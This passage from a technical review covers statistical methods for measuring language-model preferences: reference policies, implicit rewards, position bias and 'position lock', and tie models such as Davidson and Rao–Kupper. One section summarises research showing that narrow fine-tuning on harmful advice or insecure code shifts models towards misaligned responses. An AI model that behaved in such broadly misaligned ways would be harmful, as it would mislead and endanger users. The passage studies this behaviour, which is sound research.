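Using *uniform chance* as the reference leaves the raw odds unchanged, because q(y) is the same for every response and cancels within each pair. The Bradley–Terry scores for the kayak and the horse therefore measure departures from uniform chance. This reference is reasonable when the options come as a fixed list. With free responses, the researcher chooses the categories, and splitting warnings into mild and stern would raise the reference probability of a warning from one-third to one-half.

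A *pretrained model* has learned to continue text but has not been trained as an assistant. It is a natural reference for measuring the total effect of later training, but it has leanings of its own. In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) compared models from Google's Gemma 2 and Meta's Llama 3 families by asking, "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" They computed the departure of one model from the other for every token in a shared list of about 85,000. Relative to a small Gemma model, a small Llama model favoured "Freedom" most, while "Love" came second from last. "Freedom" scored above "Love" in all 21 pairings of models from the two families. The pretrained versions of the two small models showed a similar contrast, with Llama ranking words about achievement higher and Gemma ranking words about relationships higher.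 Measuring each chatbot against its own pretrained version would have hidden any part of this contrast that later training left unchanged.

The double asterisk that starts bold text came last, below "Love". A log-ratio reflects formatting habits as readily as values, so researchers have to decide which departures from the reference policy are of interest.

An *earlier checkpoint*, a saved copy of the model from partway through training, isolates the effect of a single training stage. This reference fits the derivation best because developers often penalise departures from the checkpoint where a stage began.

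A *written specification* is harder to use as a reference because a developer's rules rarely give probabilities, such as a 30% chance that a chatbot should warn the user. If the rules require the chatbot to always warn, answering and refusing have a reference probability of zero, so their log-ratios are undefined. Researchers could give the rules to another model and use its answers as the reference, but these would also reflect that model's tendencies.

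A 60% share in a human panel usually means that about 60 in 100 people chose the option, while for a language model it means that one policy produced the option in 60% of repeated draws. The percentages can be compared as numbers, but the first reflects variation between people and the second reflects variation between draws from the same policy.

Gonzalez-Bonorino, Biriukova and Capra (2026) found in *Synthetic Cultural Agents from Aggregate Anchors* that training a system towards a population's values does not guarantee that it will match the population's answers. They used direct preference optimisation to train a separate version of Meta's Llama 3.1 8B Instruct for each of 16 countries. For each country, they labelled one of two artificial responses as preferred according to whether the country scored above or below zero on traits such as trust and patience in an international survey.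 On questions from a different survey, the models' trust scores had a rank correlation of 0.74 with the countries' original scores. It remained unclear whether the models' answers matched those that people in these countries had given to the same questions.

### Pairwise reference alignment

"Reference" can also mean a set of judgements about which response is better. In Li (2026), *Pairwise Reference Alignment as a Model-Level Ordinal Observable*, the reference is a set of prompts, each with a preferred and a rejected response. The labels might come from people, experts or another model. Pairwise reference alignment is the probability that the language model scores the preferred response higher than the rejected one, for a pair drawn at random. Li also defines a margin, the preferred response's score minus the rejected one's, which retains information about how strongly the model favors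 one response over the other.

Li tested eight models from the Qwen2.5 family on 5,120 pairs from RewardBench, a benchmark for reward models. Each response's score was the average log-probability per token that the model gave it. Agreement with the labels rose from 61% for the smallest pretrained model to 73% for the largest, which has 7 billion parameters. The instruction-tuned version of the largest model reached 77%. Agreement was high for code and lower for questions about safety and refusals, so the overall figure depends on the mix of pairs.

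These figures measure agreement with the labels rather than departure from a reference policy. We can calculate the departure from Li's results because the pretrained and instruction-trained models scored the same pairs. For the 7-billion-parameter models, the average margin was 0.20 nats per token before instruction training and 0.35 after, a departure of 0.15. More than half of the final margin was therefore present before instruction training, and a researcher who saw only the 77% might greatly overestimate that training's effect.

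Li warns that likelihood is not preference, since a response can be probable because it is short, typical in style or conventionally formatted. Subtracting the reference policy's margin removes the part of this effect that both models share, but not any change in style that came with the training.

### Margins before and after fine-tuning

Two other studies from 2026 use margins to track emergent misalignment, in which training a model on a narrow kind of harmful material makes it behave badly on unrelated topics. In *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?*, Haseeb and Tahir (2026) trained three copies of Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on harmful medical advice, risky financial advice and recommendations of extreme sports. They computed each copy's margin between a misaligned and an aligned response to the same prompt, then subtracted the original model's margin. The difference is a log-odds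 shift, averaged per token.

On ten validation prompts, each of the three copies shifted towards the misaligned response by an average of about 0.29 nats per token, and did so on nine of the ten prompts. On nine other prompts, the raw margins of the three copies were within 0.03 of zero, so a researcher who looked only at raw margins would have seen no preference for either response. All the test responses came from the copy trained on medical advice, which may have biased the comparison. Haseeb and Tahir also point out that the shift does not directly estimate how often a model produces misaligned responses of its own, which they measured separately.

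A positive shift can also have a benign cause. In *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, Nadaf (2026) trained Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct on code with security flaws, and separately on the same code presented as teaching material. Nadaf measured the margin for misaligned responses on unrelated prompts at six points up to training step 375. The margin rose on average in both cases. When the models wrote their own answers, a judge model rated 1.8% to 5.2% as misaligned after training on the insecure code and 4.5% to 8.0% after training on the educational version. The original model produced no misaligned answers.

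When the original checkpoint is the reference, training on the insecure code appears to have made the model favour misaligned responses, but so does training on the harmless control. The model trained on the educational version is a better reference for isolating the effect of harmful intent, because it was trained on the same code for a similar amount of time. Nadaf found that, at the first training step, the insecure code pushed the margin towards misalignment more strongly than the educational version did, but the difference was only about 7% of the push common to both.

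The derivation of the implicit reward uses the log-ratio of the whole response, which is the sum over its tokens, so a per-token average is not an implicit reward. The sum and the average can rank responses differently. A 10-token response with an average log-ratio of 0.5 has a total of 5, while a 100-token response with an average of 0.1 has a total of 10. The average log-ratio is still useful for describing a change from the reference policy because it is less sensitive to length. *Compression Precedes, Content Decides* (2026) uses two separate measures, an implicit reward that sums log-ratios over tokens and a per-token margin that doesn't involve a reference policy.

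### Limits of the method

A researcher who knows both policies exactly still cannot fully recover the reward. Adding 5 to the rewards for answering, refusing and warning would leave the best policy unchanged, because Z would cancel the increase. Rafailov and colleagues prove more generally that rewards lead to the same preferences and the same best policy if they differ by an amount that depends only on the prompt. A researcher therefore cannot tell from the log-ratios whether a system "likes" or "dislikes" all of its options, or whether a warning about medicine has a higher reward than a warning about finance.

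Developers know the β they used in training, but outsiders rarely do. *Compression Precedes, Content Decides*, for example, sets it to 0.1. Without knowing β, researchers can't tell whether the shift of 1.10 towards warning comes from a reward gap of 1.10 with β at 1 or a gap of 0.11 with β at 0.1. They can still compare gaps within one system if β is the same throughout, but comparing gaps between systems requires knowing each system's β. Some papers, including *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026), use β for the inverse of the quantity used here.

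Sampling the system and the reference policy at different temperatures can create an apparent departure. If researchers used one model as both system and reference but halved the temperature for the system, its log-odds of choosing the kayak over the horse would double, which would look like a shift in preference. Researchers should sample both policies at the same temperature and report it.

The reference must also give some probability to every response that the system gives. If q(y) is zero and p(y) is not, the KL divergence is infinite, and no finite reward could have produced the system's policy. *Differential Information* (Won, Lee and colleagues, 2025) assumes that no probability is zero. This assumption holds for language models before any software removes unlikely tokens, but it can fail for written rules. It also fails in the economic version, where *Rational Inattention, Optimal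 Consideration Sets* finds that many options typically receive no consideration.

Very small probabilities also cause problems. If one model gives a nonsense token a probability of one in a billion and another gives it one in a million, the log-ratio is 6.9, far larger than any in the medical example, though neither model would produce the token in practice. Christian and colleagues addressed this by multiplying each log-ratio by the average of the two probabilities. In a test where they had deliberately raised the probability of ten words about authority, this weighted score recovered the words better than the alternatives they tried. It is good for finding the changes that matter in practice, but it is no longer an implicit reward. In the medical example, it would reduce the figure for warning from 1.10 to 0.22.

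A more basic difficulty is that the formula fits any two policies that give every response some probability. If the log-ratio is used as the reward, the system's policy always comes out as the best one. Christian and colleagues could compute the reward that would turn Gemma into Llama, although Llama was not trained from Gemma. A new prompt template would also produce log-ratios, and so an implicit reward, without any optimisation. The log-ratio always describes how two policies differ, and Won and colleagues interpret it this way, as the information that would update the reference into the system. Calling it a preference requires evidence that the system's policy came from a trade-off between reward and closeness to the reference.

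The training history can provide evidence for this account, which is plausible if developers trained the system from the reference with a KL penalty, although training may stop short of the best policy. Even then, the reward may combine the views of many people. Halpern and colleagues show that, under ideal conditions, the ratio of the trained policy to the reference ranks responses by how often a randomly chosen annotator would prefer them to a randomly chosen alternative. A response that most people find acceptable can therefore rank above another response, even if a narrow majority prefers the other one. The system may still favour the higher-ranked response in its choices, but the log-ratio doesn't show that any individual annotator would agree.

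Researchers can also test whether fixed rewards predict new choices. Matějka and McKay prove that, in their model, the ratio between two options' probabilities stays the same when only a third option's payoff changes. In the medical example, the system answers six times as often as it refuses. Suppose developers improve the wording of the warning, and warnings rise from 30% to 35%. If the system fits their model, answers and refusals should shrink in proportion, to about 56% and 9%. If all the new warnings replaced refusals, answers would outnumber refusals by twelve to one, and a change in the reward for warning alone could not explain the result.

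## Separating preferences from position and label habits

If the kayak is always Option A, a system that habitually answers "A" will seem to prefer kayaks. *Position bias* is a tendency to pick an option because of its place or label rather than its content. *Aggregation of pairwise comparisons with reduction of biases* (2019) traces observations of this bias back to 1969.

We can separate this habit from preference by adding a term to the Bradley–Terry model. Let d be the kayak's score minus the horse's, and let b be the effect of being listed first. The log-odds of choosing the kayak are then d + b when the kayak is listed first and d − b when the horse is. In the usual format, the first option is also labelled "Option A", so b combines the effects of position and label.

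### Two ways to average over the orders

Suppose that b is 2 and d is 0.5, so the system slightly favours the kayak but strongly favours whatever comes first:

| Order | Log-odds of choosing the kayak | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Kayak first | 0.5 + 2 = 2.5 | 92% |
| Horse first | 0.5 − 2 = −1.5 | 18% |
| Average | 0.5 | 55% |

Averaging the log-odds recovers the value difference of 0.5, because b cancels. An unbiased system with this difference would choose the kayak 62% of the time. Averaging the probabilities gives only 55%, which corresponds to log-odds of about 0.21, less than half the true difference.

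The loss comes from the shape of the curve that turns log-odds into probabilities. Near a probability p, a small change in log-odds moves the probability by p(1 − p) times that change. For an unbiased system choosing between equal options, p is 0.5 and the multiplier is 0.25. With b at 2, p is 0.88 in one order and 0.12 in the other, so the multiplier is about 0.105 in both. This is about 0.42 times the unbiased multiplier, and 0.42 × 0.5 is 0.21.

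In *OSCAR*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) derive this factor for language models that judge other models' responses. A judge that picks the first of two equally good responses 90% of the time will appear to respond to quality only 36% as strongly as it really does. They tested the prediction on prompts not used to estimate the bias. Across 15 judges, the observed and predicted shrinkage had a correlation of 0.99 on a logarithmic scale. For Meta's Llama-4-Scout, the estimated sensitivity to quality rose from 0.36 to 0.67 when they included a position term.

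The shrinkage is also uneven. If d were 4 instead of 0.5, averaging the probabilities would give log-odds of 2.74, a loss of about a third instead of more than half. Averaging therefore distorts the scale as well as changing its unit, because it shrinks small preference gaps by a larger proportion than large ones.

Averaging probabilities identifies the preferred option in a pair, because under this model the kayak's average is above 50% exactly when it has the higher score. The average also predicts how often the system will choose the kayak if the order is random. But it is a poor measure of how far apart two scores are, especially when comparing pairs or systems with different amounts of bias.

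Averaging log-odds gives better distances and works even if b differs from pair to pair, but researchers need the model's actual probabilities rather than estimates from small samples. More than half the time, if asked ten times in each order, the system in the example would give the same answer all ten times in at least one order, which would make the estimated log-odds infinite.

When only sampled answers are available, researchers can fit the scores and the bias together by maximum likelihood, provided they recorded the order of the options. *Interpretable Feature Discovery from Unstructured Data Using LLMs and Statistical Choice Models* (2026) fits one position term for all pairs, while Liu and colleagues fit one for each judge. With a shared term, researchers can use pairs with split answers to estimate the bias in pairs with unanimous answers, but the estimate will be wrong wherever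 the bias varies with the content. All these corrections assume that the bias adds to the log-odds. Researchers cannot test that assumption with a single pair, because the score difference and the bias can be adjusted to match any two shares of answers, one for each order.

### "Always pick A" as an expression of indifference

Mazeika and colleagues average each pair's choice probabilities over both orders. In an appendix to *Utility Engineering*, they defend this by treating a repeated letter as a learned way of expressing indifference. In pairs without a clear winner, GPT-4o tended to answer "A" in both orders, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet tended to answer "B". If both models were indifferent in those pairs, averaging correctly records an even split.

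Across many language models, scores fitted to answers averaged over both orders of the options predicted held-out choices much better than scores fitted without averaging. In a separate test, GPT-4o chose between a car and a sum of money, with the options presented in both orders. Regardless of order, it chose the car over $1,000 and chose $10,000 over the car. When the sum was $3,000, it answered "A" in both orders.

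This is good evidence against the worry that a model with position bias has no preferences, since GPT-4o clearly responded to the amount of money. It is weaker evidence that GPT-4o was indifferent at $3,000, because the constant-bias model predicts the same pattern without a strategy for expressing indifference. Under that model, GPT-4o is more likely to choose the first option in both orders when the value difference is smaller than b, and the option it values more when the difference is larger than b. GPT-4o might therefore have valued the car at $4,000 and still answered "A" in both orders when the alternative was $3,000.

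The improvement in held-out fit also doesn't show what caused the habit. Averaging removes an influence on the answers that is unrelated to the options, so it should improve predictions whatever the cause. A more informative test would compare the averaged scores with scores from a model that includes a position term.

The habit appears mainly in close pairs, but both explanations predict this, so it doesn't help tell them apart. Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, asked 12 models to choose between investments and found that changes in presentation visibly altered choices only when the models were nearly indifferent between the options.

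Smaller changes in the sum would be more informative. If GPT-4o were indifferent between the car and $3,000, it should take $3,100 over the car in both orders. If it kept answering "A", that would suggest either a preferential gap or a real difference in value too small to overcome the bias. The amounts Mazeika and colleagues report are too far apart to distinguish these possibilities.

Psychologists face the same problem when people compare two stimuli and have to guess if they can't tell them apart. In *The Indecision Model of Psychophysical Performance in Dual-Presentation Tasks*, García-Pérez and Alcalá-Quintana (2017) explain that biased guesses get mixed up with what people perceive, and propose letting people report that they are undecided. In their model, people guess within a range of uncertainty. The rival account has no such range and treats bias as a shift in the point at which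 people switch answers.

*Decoupling sensory from decisional choice biases in perceptual decision making* fits both accounts to people's judgements of whether a stimulus was turned clockwise or anticlockwise. The shifted switching point fitted better in 18 of the 19 sets of results with a clear decision bias. This is not direct evidence about GPT-4o, but researchers could run the same comparison with the car and many sums of money. If GPT-4o used "A" to express indifference, the letter alone should decide its choice over some range of sums, and the order should hardly matter outside that range. If it had a constant bias, its log-odds of taking the money should rise with the sum in both orders, and the two orders should stay 2b apart at every sum.

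### Position lock

Won, Jang and Kim (2026), in *When Counterbalancing Hides the Bias*, draw a more pessimistic conclusion from the same behaviour. They use the term *position lock* for a model that returns the same letter whatever the letter stands for. They compare it to a student who marks the first option on every paper without reading the question. If the examiner swaps the options on half the papers, the student's answers split exactly evenly between the two options and look like balanced judgement.

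Nine language models each answered 18 dilemmas written in Korean, such as a conflict between fairness and the overall benefit. No rule decided the answers. Each model answered each dilemma 40 times with a single letter, 20 times in each order of the options. The extremity score, computed from the pooled answers, is 0 if every dilemma splits evenly and 1 if the model always makes the same choice within each dilemma. A dilemma counted as locked if the same letter won a majority in both orders.

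On the fairness dilemma, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 answered "B" all 40 times, whichever option carried that label, so its pooled share was 50%. A researcher who looked only at the pooled share would call Opus balanced. Claude Fable 5 changed its letter when the options moved and chose the same option in 93% of its answers.

Won and colleagues then gave the three models with the lowest extremity scores the same dilemmas by other routes. They had originally reached the two Claude models through Anthropic's command-line program and DeepSeek's model through a program that left little room for reasoning. They now used the developers' programming interfaces directly, with reasoning off where possible and then on:

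| Model | Original program | Direct, reasoning off | Direct, reasoning on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.34 (11 locked) | 0.66 (7 locked) | 0.64 (4 locked) |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.48 (9 locked) | 0.79 (5 locked) | 0.67 (3 locked) |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 0.06 (18 locked) | no usable answers | 0.63 (4 locked) |

With 20 answers in each order, a model choosing at random would produce about six locked dilemmas out of 18. The evidence of a lock is very strong for DeepSeek and reasonable for Opus, but Sonnet's nine could be due to chance, as Won and colleagues acknowledge. They also report a correlation of −0.986 between extremity and the share of locked dilemmas. Most of this correlation follows from how extremity is scored, because the answers to a locked dilemma split nearly evenly and so add almost nothing to the score.

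The experiment also doesn't isolate which part of the access route produces the lock, though the route clearly matters. Opus's extremity score nearly doubled between two conditions with reasoning off in both. Even with reasoning on and set to maximum effort, Opus used it for only 127 of 720 answers. When Won and colleagues added a general system prompt for an AI agent to the direct interface, Opus's shares moved by 17 percentage points on average but still did not resemble those from the command-line program.

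The DeepSeek result is the best evidence against treating a repeated letter as a sign of indifference. With the original program, the model answered "B" 95% of the time and appeared neutral on everything. When allowed to reason, it showed clear leanings on most of the same dilemmas. Someone who agrees with Mazeika and colleagues could reply that the model really was indifferent when it could not reason. Won and colleagues do not claim that the answers with reasoning are the model's true values. They also did not vary the options, so we don't know whether slightly improving either one would have decided DeepSeek's choice, as it would if the model were indifferent.

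The car experiment varied the options, but it covered only one model under one form of access. Applying the same method to the locked dilemmas would be a better test than either study ran. If raising the stakes on one side broke the lock, the model was at least taking the options into account, and smaller changes could then show how close they were in value. If nothing broke it, the even split would not be evidence about value.

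Through the direct interface with reasoning off, Opus refused to give a letter in 74 of 720 answers, but it never refused through the command-line program. Some of the letters it gave through that program may therefore have been given in place of a refusal. This partly supports the idea of a letter as a placeholder, but a model can refuse to choose for reasons other than indifference.

Sampling alone can also miss a substantial preference when the system is locked onto one letter. Suppose the preference d is 1, which would give a 73% share without bias, and the bias b is 6. The system would return the same letter in all 40 answers about 86% of the time, and the pooled share would be 50.3%. The log-odds in the two orders, 7 and −5, would still average to 1, so a researcher who could read the logits would find the preference.

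Position lock may be less common in some newer models. Claude Opus 5 locked on at most one of the 18 dilemmas in English at every level of reasoning effort, although it locked on three in a separate run in Korean. Won and colleagues recommend reporting the share of locked dilemmas beside any measure of how decided a model is. This requires no extra questions if the researchers have already presented the options in both orders.

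### Remedies and what they leave uncorrected

Random labels help separate a model's bias towards a label from its bias towards a position. If Option A always comes first, swapping the two items cannot distinguish these biases. Researchers can separate them by using other labels or by listing B before A. The evidence on which bias is stronger is mixed. *GYROval* (2026) cites one study in which the label mattered more than the position, and another in which 43 models remained biased towards "A" even with the options in random order. Position mattered more in *Overwhelmed by Choice* (2026), which used lists of up to 160 candidates and found that models favoured early candidates even when the numbering ran backwards.

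Randomizing the labels averages out any preference for particular letters, but not any preference for the option listed first. It also shrinks the measured differences in value between options, just as averaging over orders does. Mazeika and colleagues found that GPT-4o's scores stayed highly correlated when they replaced A and B with labels such as Red and Blue or 1 and 2. This suggests that the ranking doesn't depend much on the labels, but it doesn't rule out a habit that affects every pair equally, because such a habit could disappear from the pooled scores.

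*Rewording the prompt* guards against a habit that a particular phrase triggers. *Bouba Beats Kiki, and Other Regularities in the Subjective Preferences of LLMs* (2026) suggests that asking which item a model would "select first", instead of which it prefers, might strengthen a bias towards items earlier in the alphabet. More often, a wording's effect had no obvious explanation, so researchers can't simply choose a neutral wording in advance.

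Changes to the prompt can have a large effect on position bias. Li (2025), in *Estimating the Error of Large Language Models at Pairwise Text Comparison*, asked six models which of two texts was better, in both orders. For short poems, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 mini chose the same position both times in 39% of pairs. Across models and types of text, changes such as translating the prompt into Chinese or dropping the system prompt altered this rate by roughly a quarter on average, raising it for most models and lowering it for others. Averaging over wordings reduces the influence of any one of them, but it does not remove a bias that appears under all of them.

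Offering *identical options* measures the bias directly, because any preference between them has to come from position or label. If both options are the same kayak, d is zero and the log-odds of choosing the first one equal b. Buchanan and Foster include indifference between identical options in their tests of consistent choice and call it reflexivity.

However, b may depend on which options are compared. In *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (2026), language models chose between texts by people and texts by models. When Llama 3.1 70B compared product descriptions, position decided 72% of the pairs that included its own writing, but 26% of the others. In the raw shares, it therefore seemed to favour its own descriptions about 20 percentage points less than those by other models. Among pairs that it decided the same way in both orders, it favoured its own descriptions 2 points more. Keeping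 only these consistent pairs removed a false preference that a single correction for b would have left in place, but it also discards the close comparisons, which carry much of the information about distances.

Comparing meaningless texts is a looser version of the same check. Li estimated error rates of 20% to 50% when models compared paragraphs of invented or random words, and mostly below 20% for slogans, poems and abstracts. This suggests that models answer less consistently when the content gives little basis for choosing. But the individual estimates look too low. If one poem in each pair is really better, a model that chooses the same position again after the order is swapped must be wrong once. Doing so for 39% of pairs therefore implies errors in at least 19.5% of answers, whereas Li's estimate for those poems was 13%.

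A *content-free prompt* replaces both options with an empty placeholder such as "N/A". Researchers use the log-odds of "A" over "B" on this prompt as a baseline and subtract them from the log-odds on the real question. This makes the content-free policy the reference policy. In the example with b at 2, the system would answer "A" 88% of the time to the empty question and 92% of the time when A was the kayak. That difference of four percentage points is 2.5 − 2 in log-odds, which recovers the value difference of 0.5 from a single presentation order.

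Using an empty question to measure a model's position or label habit works only if the habit is the same when the question has content. An empty question is unusual, so a model might refuse to answer or choose a letter that it would rarely use otherwise. The baseline also has to come from the same model under the same conditions. In four-option questions, *SCOPE* (2025) found that OpenAI's ChatGPT models and Meta's LLaMA models picked the first option most often, while Claude 3 Haiku and Gemini 1.5 Pro favoured the last. The habit can also vary between runs of one model. *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* reports that GPT-3.5 chose the first text 11% of the time in one run of a comparison and 49% of the time when the same comparison was run again that day.

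Researchers can avoid the odd question by estimating the baseline from the real answers. *LLM Comparative Assessment* (2023) reweights the model's probabilities until the model chooses each position equally often across all comparisons. This subtracts the same constant from every log-odds, so it recovers b exactly if b is the same for every pair and each pair appears in both orders.

To save questions, *Efficient LLM Comparative Assessment* (2024) asks about each pair in only one order and estimates a similar term as the log-odds of the average probability of choosing the first position. This estimate is accurate only when the options are close in value. With a true bias b of 2 and value differences of 0.5, it is about 1.9. With differences of 4, the system usually chooses the better option in either position, so it chooses the first position only 56% of the time and the estimate falls to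 0.23.

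## Counting answers of no preference

The Bradley–Terry and Thurstone models allow only two results per comparison, so a researcher has to decide how to handle answers of no preference. The researcher can forbid such an answer, drop it, count it as half a win for each option, model it as a tie, or report it as a separate outcome. This decision can change both the measured size of a preference and the ranking.

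### One set of answers

Suppose a language model compares the kayak with the horse 100 times. It names the kayak in 40 answers, the horse in 10 and neither in 50. The gap below is the kayak's score minus the horse's, in log-odds:

| Treatment | What happens to the 50 answers | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| Forbid | The model has to name an option instead | Unknown without a new experiment |
| Drop | The researcher removes them | 1.39 |
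| Split | Each option gets 25 | 0.62 |
| Davidson model | They count as ties, with a tie parameter of 2.5 | 1.39 |
| Rao–Kupper model | They count as ties, with a threshold of 3.67 | 0.90 |
| Report separately | They appear as a 50% no-preference rate | 1.39 among the other answers |

*Forbidding* the no-preference answer changes the question, so we can't tell from these data what the result would be. If all the no-preference answers moved to the kayak and the other 50 answers stayed as they were, the split would be 90 to 10 and the gap would be 2.20. If all the no-preference answers moved to the horse instead, the gap would be −0.41 and the model would seem to prefer the horse.

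When a neutral option is removed, the answers it would have received can move mostly to one side. In *Preference Reasoning under Indeterminacy in Large Language Models* (2026), language models had to judge whether an item was among an agent's top choices when a tie in the agent's preferences left the matter open. When the prompt no longer offered "uncertain", almost all of the "uncertain" answers became "yes". These questions were about someone else's preferences, and a habit of saying "yes" may not carry over to a model's own choices between two options. Still, the result is a reason not to assume that forced answers will divide evenly.

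A model can also give a no-preference answer when the prompt forbids it. Chawla and colleagues discard any reply to a forced-choice prompt that names neither option, so their method doesn't count these answers.

*Dropping* the no-preference answers leaves 40 against 10, a log ratio of ln 4, or 1.39. Lee (2026), in *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?*, defends this for people's comparisons of chatbots on the grounds that a tie doesn't show which side is better. Lee wants to work out how many judgements it takes to detect any difference at all, and dropping ties gives a best case for that purpose. By Lee's formula, if one side gets 80% of the decisive answers, a 90% chance of detecting the difference requires about 29 decisive answers, or 58 answers in all if half are ties. But a tie can still be informative about the size of a difference, which a preference scale is supposed to measure.

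*Splitting* the answers gives 65 against 35. Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote on replies from two anonymous chatbots, has treated ties this way. Splitting is simple, but standard software would then overstate the uncertainty. It would treat the data as 100 forced answers and give the 65% share a standard error of 4.8 percentage points. The correct figure is 3.2, because results that include half-points vary less than results that are all wins or losses.

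*Reporting the answers separately* keeps all the information, but it gives the researcher two numbers for every pair instead of one scale. The model names an option in 50% of its answers, with a 95% confidence interval of about 40% to 60%, and the gap among those answers is 1.39, with an interval of 0.69 to 2.08. The first number measures decisiveness and the second measures direction. A departure from a reference policy can be separated into the same two parts.

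It also helps to separate the kinds of answer that name neither option. *Implementing Rational Choice Functions with LLMs* (Karnysheva, Drescher and Klakow, 2025) allows four results for each question: one option, the other, indifference, or an invalid reply. Its example is an assistant that reminds someone what to take in the rain. A person may be indifferent between an umbrella and a raincoat, but an assistant with a strict ranking would suggest the raincoat every time both were available.

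### The Rao–Kupper and Davidson models

Both tie models extend Bradley–Terry with one extra parameter. Write X for e^s(x) and Y for e^s(y), where s is an option's score. In the model that Rao and Kupper published in 1967,

P(x) = X / (X + θY)

P(y) = Y / (θX + Y)

P(neither) = (θ² − 1)XY / [(X + θY)(θX + Y)]

This is a random utility model with a threshold. The system compares the two noisy totals and names an option only if its total is higher by more than ln θ. Otherwise the result is a tie. When θ is 1, the threshold is zero, ties disappear, and the formulas reduce to Bradley–Terry.

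Davidson's model, from 1970, has the same denominator for all three answers:

P(x) = X / [X + Y + ν√(XY)]

P(y) = Y / [X + Y + ν√(XY)]

P(neither) = ν√(XY) / [X + Y + ν√(XY)]

In Davidson's model, "neither" acts like a third option whose score is the average of the other two scores plus ln ν. Davidson started from an axiom of the psychologist Duncan Luce, under which the odds between two answers do not depend on what other answers are available. Setting ν to zero gives the Bradley–Terry model again.

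In Davidson's model, P(x)/P(y) equals X/Y. For the kayak and the horse, this is 40/10, so the gap is ln 4, or 1.39. The ratio P(neither)/√(P(x)P(y)) equals ν, which is 0.50/0.20, or 2.5. The 50 ties affect only ν, so with a single pair, dropping them would not change the gap.

In the Rao–Kupper model, the odds of naming the kayak rather than giving any other answer are X/(θY), which is 40/60. The odds of naming the horse are Y/(θX), or 10/90. Dividing the first odds by the second gives (X/Y)² = 6, so X/Y is 2.45 and the gap is 0.90. Multiplying them gives 1/θ² = 0.074, so θ is 3.67 and the system needs a lead of 1.30 in log-odds before it names an option.

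The figure of 0.90 is also the average of the log-odds from counting every tie against the kayak (−0.41) and from counting every tie in its favour (2.20). Splitting the ties instead averages the two shares, 40% and 90%, which gives 65%, or log-odds of 0.62. Averaging probabilities shrinks the gap here, as it did with the two presentation orders.

### When the choice of treatment matters

These gaps differ mostly in their units. Suppose the answers for the horse and the cloud storage account also divide 40, 10 and 50. Each tie model then doubles its gap to predict the answers for the kayak and the storage account. Davidson's model predicts 59% for the kayak, 4% for the storage account and 37% for neither, and the Rao–Kupper model predicts 62%, 4% and 34%. Distinguishing these two predictions would take well over a thousand answers. Splitting gives the kayak 78% of the points, as does Davidson's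 model. A gap of 1.39 from one study is therefore not evidence of a stronger preference than a gap of 0.90 from another if the two studies treated ties differently.

The assumptions' predictions differ more when the researcher removes the no-preference answer. By Luce's axiom, the odds between the kayak and the horse should stay at four to one, so the kayak would win 80% of forced choices. If the system has a threshold and forcing removes it, the kayak would win only 71%, because many of the extra answers come from cases where either option may be slightly ahead. If the system flips a coin whenever it would have answered no preference, the figure is 65%. About 200 forced answers would usually be enough to tell 80% from 71%, so a researcher who has collected answers in both formats can check which assumption is closer.

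The treatment of ties also matters when some pairs produce many more no-preference answers than others. Suppose a second pair, which shares no option with the first, divides 8, 2 and 90 between one option, the other and no preference. Dropping ties gives a gap of 1.39 for both pairs, although the model named an option five times as often in the first. Splitting them gives gaps of 0.62 and 0.12. The better treatment depends on why the model gave no preference. If it meant that the options were nearly equal in value, 1.39 is too large for the second pair, but if it was avoiding a topic, 0.12 is too small.

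A tie model normally uses the same tie parameter for both pairs, so the ties affect the estimated gaps. Fitting Davidson's model to both pairs by maximum likelihood gives a tie parameter of 6.5 and gaps of 2.4 and 0.5. A gap of 2.4 implies that the kayak beats the horse eleven to one among answers that named an option, but the actual ratio was four to one. The model can fit different tie rates only by using different gaps, so it raises the first gap and lowers the second. It also fits badly, predicting 64% ties for the first pair and 76% for the second, compared with actual rates of 50% and 90%.

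When researchers ask about every pair equally often, Davidson's explicit tie model ranks the options in the same order as a points table with one point for a win and half a point for a tie. It also predicts when ties should occur. *Prompt Perturbation for Reliable LLM Evaluation over Comparison Graphs* (2026) is therefore only partly right to call an explicit tie model more natural than counting half-wins.

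### Forced and neutral scales for GPT-4o

In the test by Khan and colleagues, GPT-4o ranked lives in different countries only when the scale had no "No preference" midpoint. They asked about each pair of the 11 countries three times in each order, at a temperature of 1.0. This gave 330 answers on the five-point scale with the midpoint and 330 on the four-point scale without it.

None of the other treatments would have worked well on the five-point data. Dropping the no-preference answers would leave nothing to analyse. Splitting them would give every country the same score, which would look like a measurement of equal value. In either tie model, the likelihood keeps rising as the tie parameter grows, and with a large enough tie parameter almost any set of scores fits the answers equally well. Only reporting the no-preference rate separately would show plainly that it was 100%. If the answers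 were independent, 330 no-preference answers in a row would also rule out a true rate much below 99%.

Khan and colleagues conclude that the country hierarchy is largely a product of the forced format. This is a fair criticism of presenting the hierarchy as a deep bias, because GPT-4o did not express it when it had another answer available. But the neutral scale does not rule out that the hierarchy has influence elsewhere. A user who asks for a decision and won't accept "no preference" puts GPT-4o in a situation closer to the forced format.

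The size of the effect also depends on the subject. In another experiment by Khan and colleagues, language models rated job applicants' cover letters on scales of four, five or six points. Only the five-point scale had a neutral midpoint. GPT-4o had rewritten each letter to express opposite cultural values, such as individualism and collectivism. Average ratings differed significantly between scales on five of the six cultural dimensions, but by less than 0.09 on a range from 0 to 1. The number of points changed along with the midpoint, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of a neutral answer. Still, the differences were much smaller than the complete switch in the country questions.

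### "Mind the Gap"

Mahajan and colleagues studied the same problem on a larger scale in January 2026, with 24 language models. They took their 16 values from principles published by Anthropic and OpenAI. They asked the models directly which of two values should generally take priority. They also gave the models dilemmas with a choice between two actions, for example by an AI system monitoring a clinical trial.

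Each type of question had a forced version and an expanded version, which added two answers, "Equal Preference" for options that deserve the same weight and "Depends" for cases where the model could not decide or the answer varied with the situation. The paper counts both as neutral. Mahajan and colleagues used five wordings of the stated questions, put the values in both orders, and set the temperature to zero. The neutrality rate is therefore the share of different questions that got a neutral answer, whereas the 50% in the kayak example came from repeating one question.

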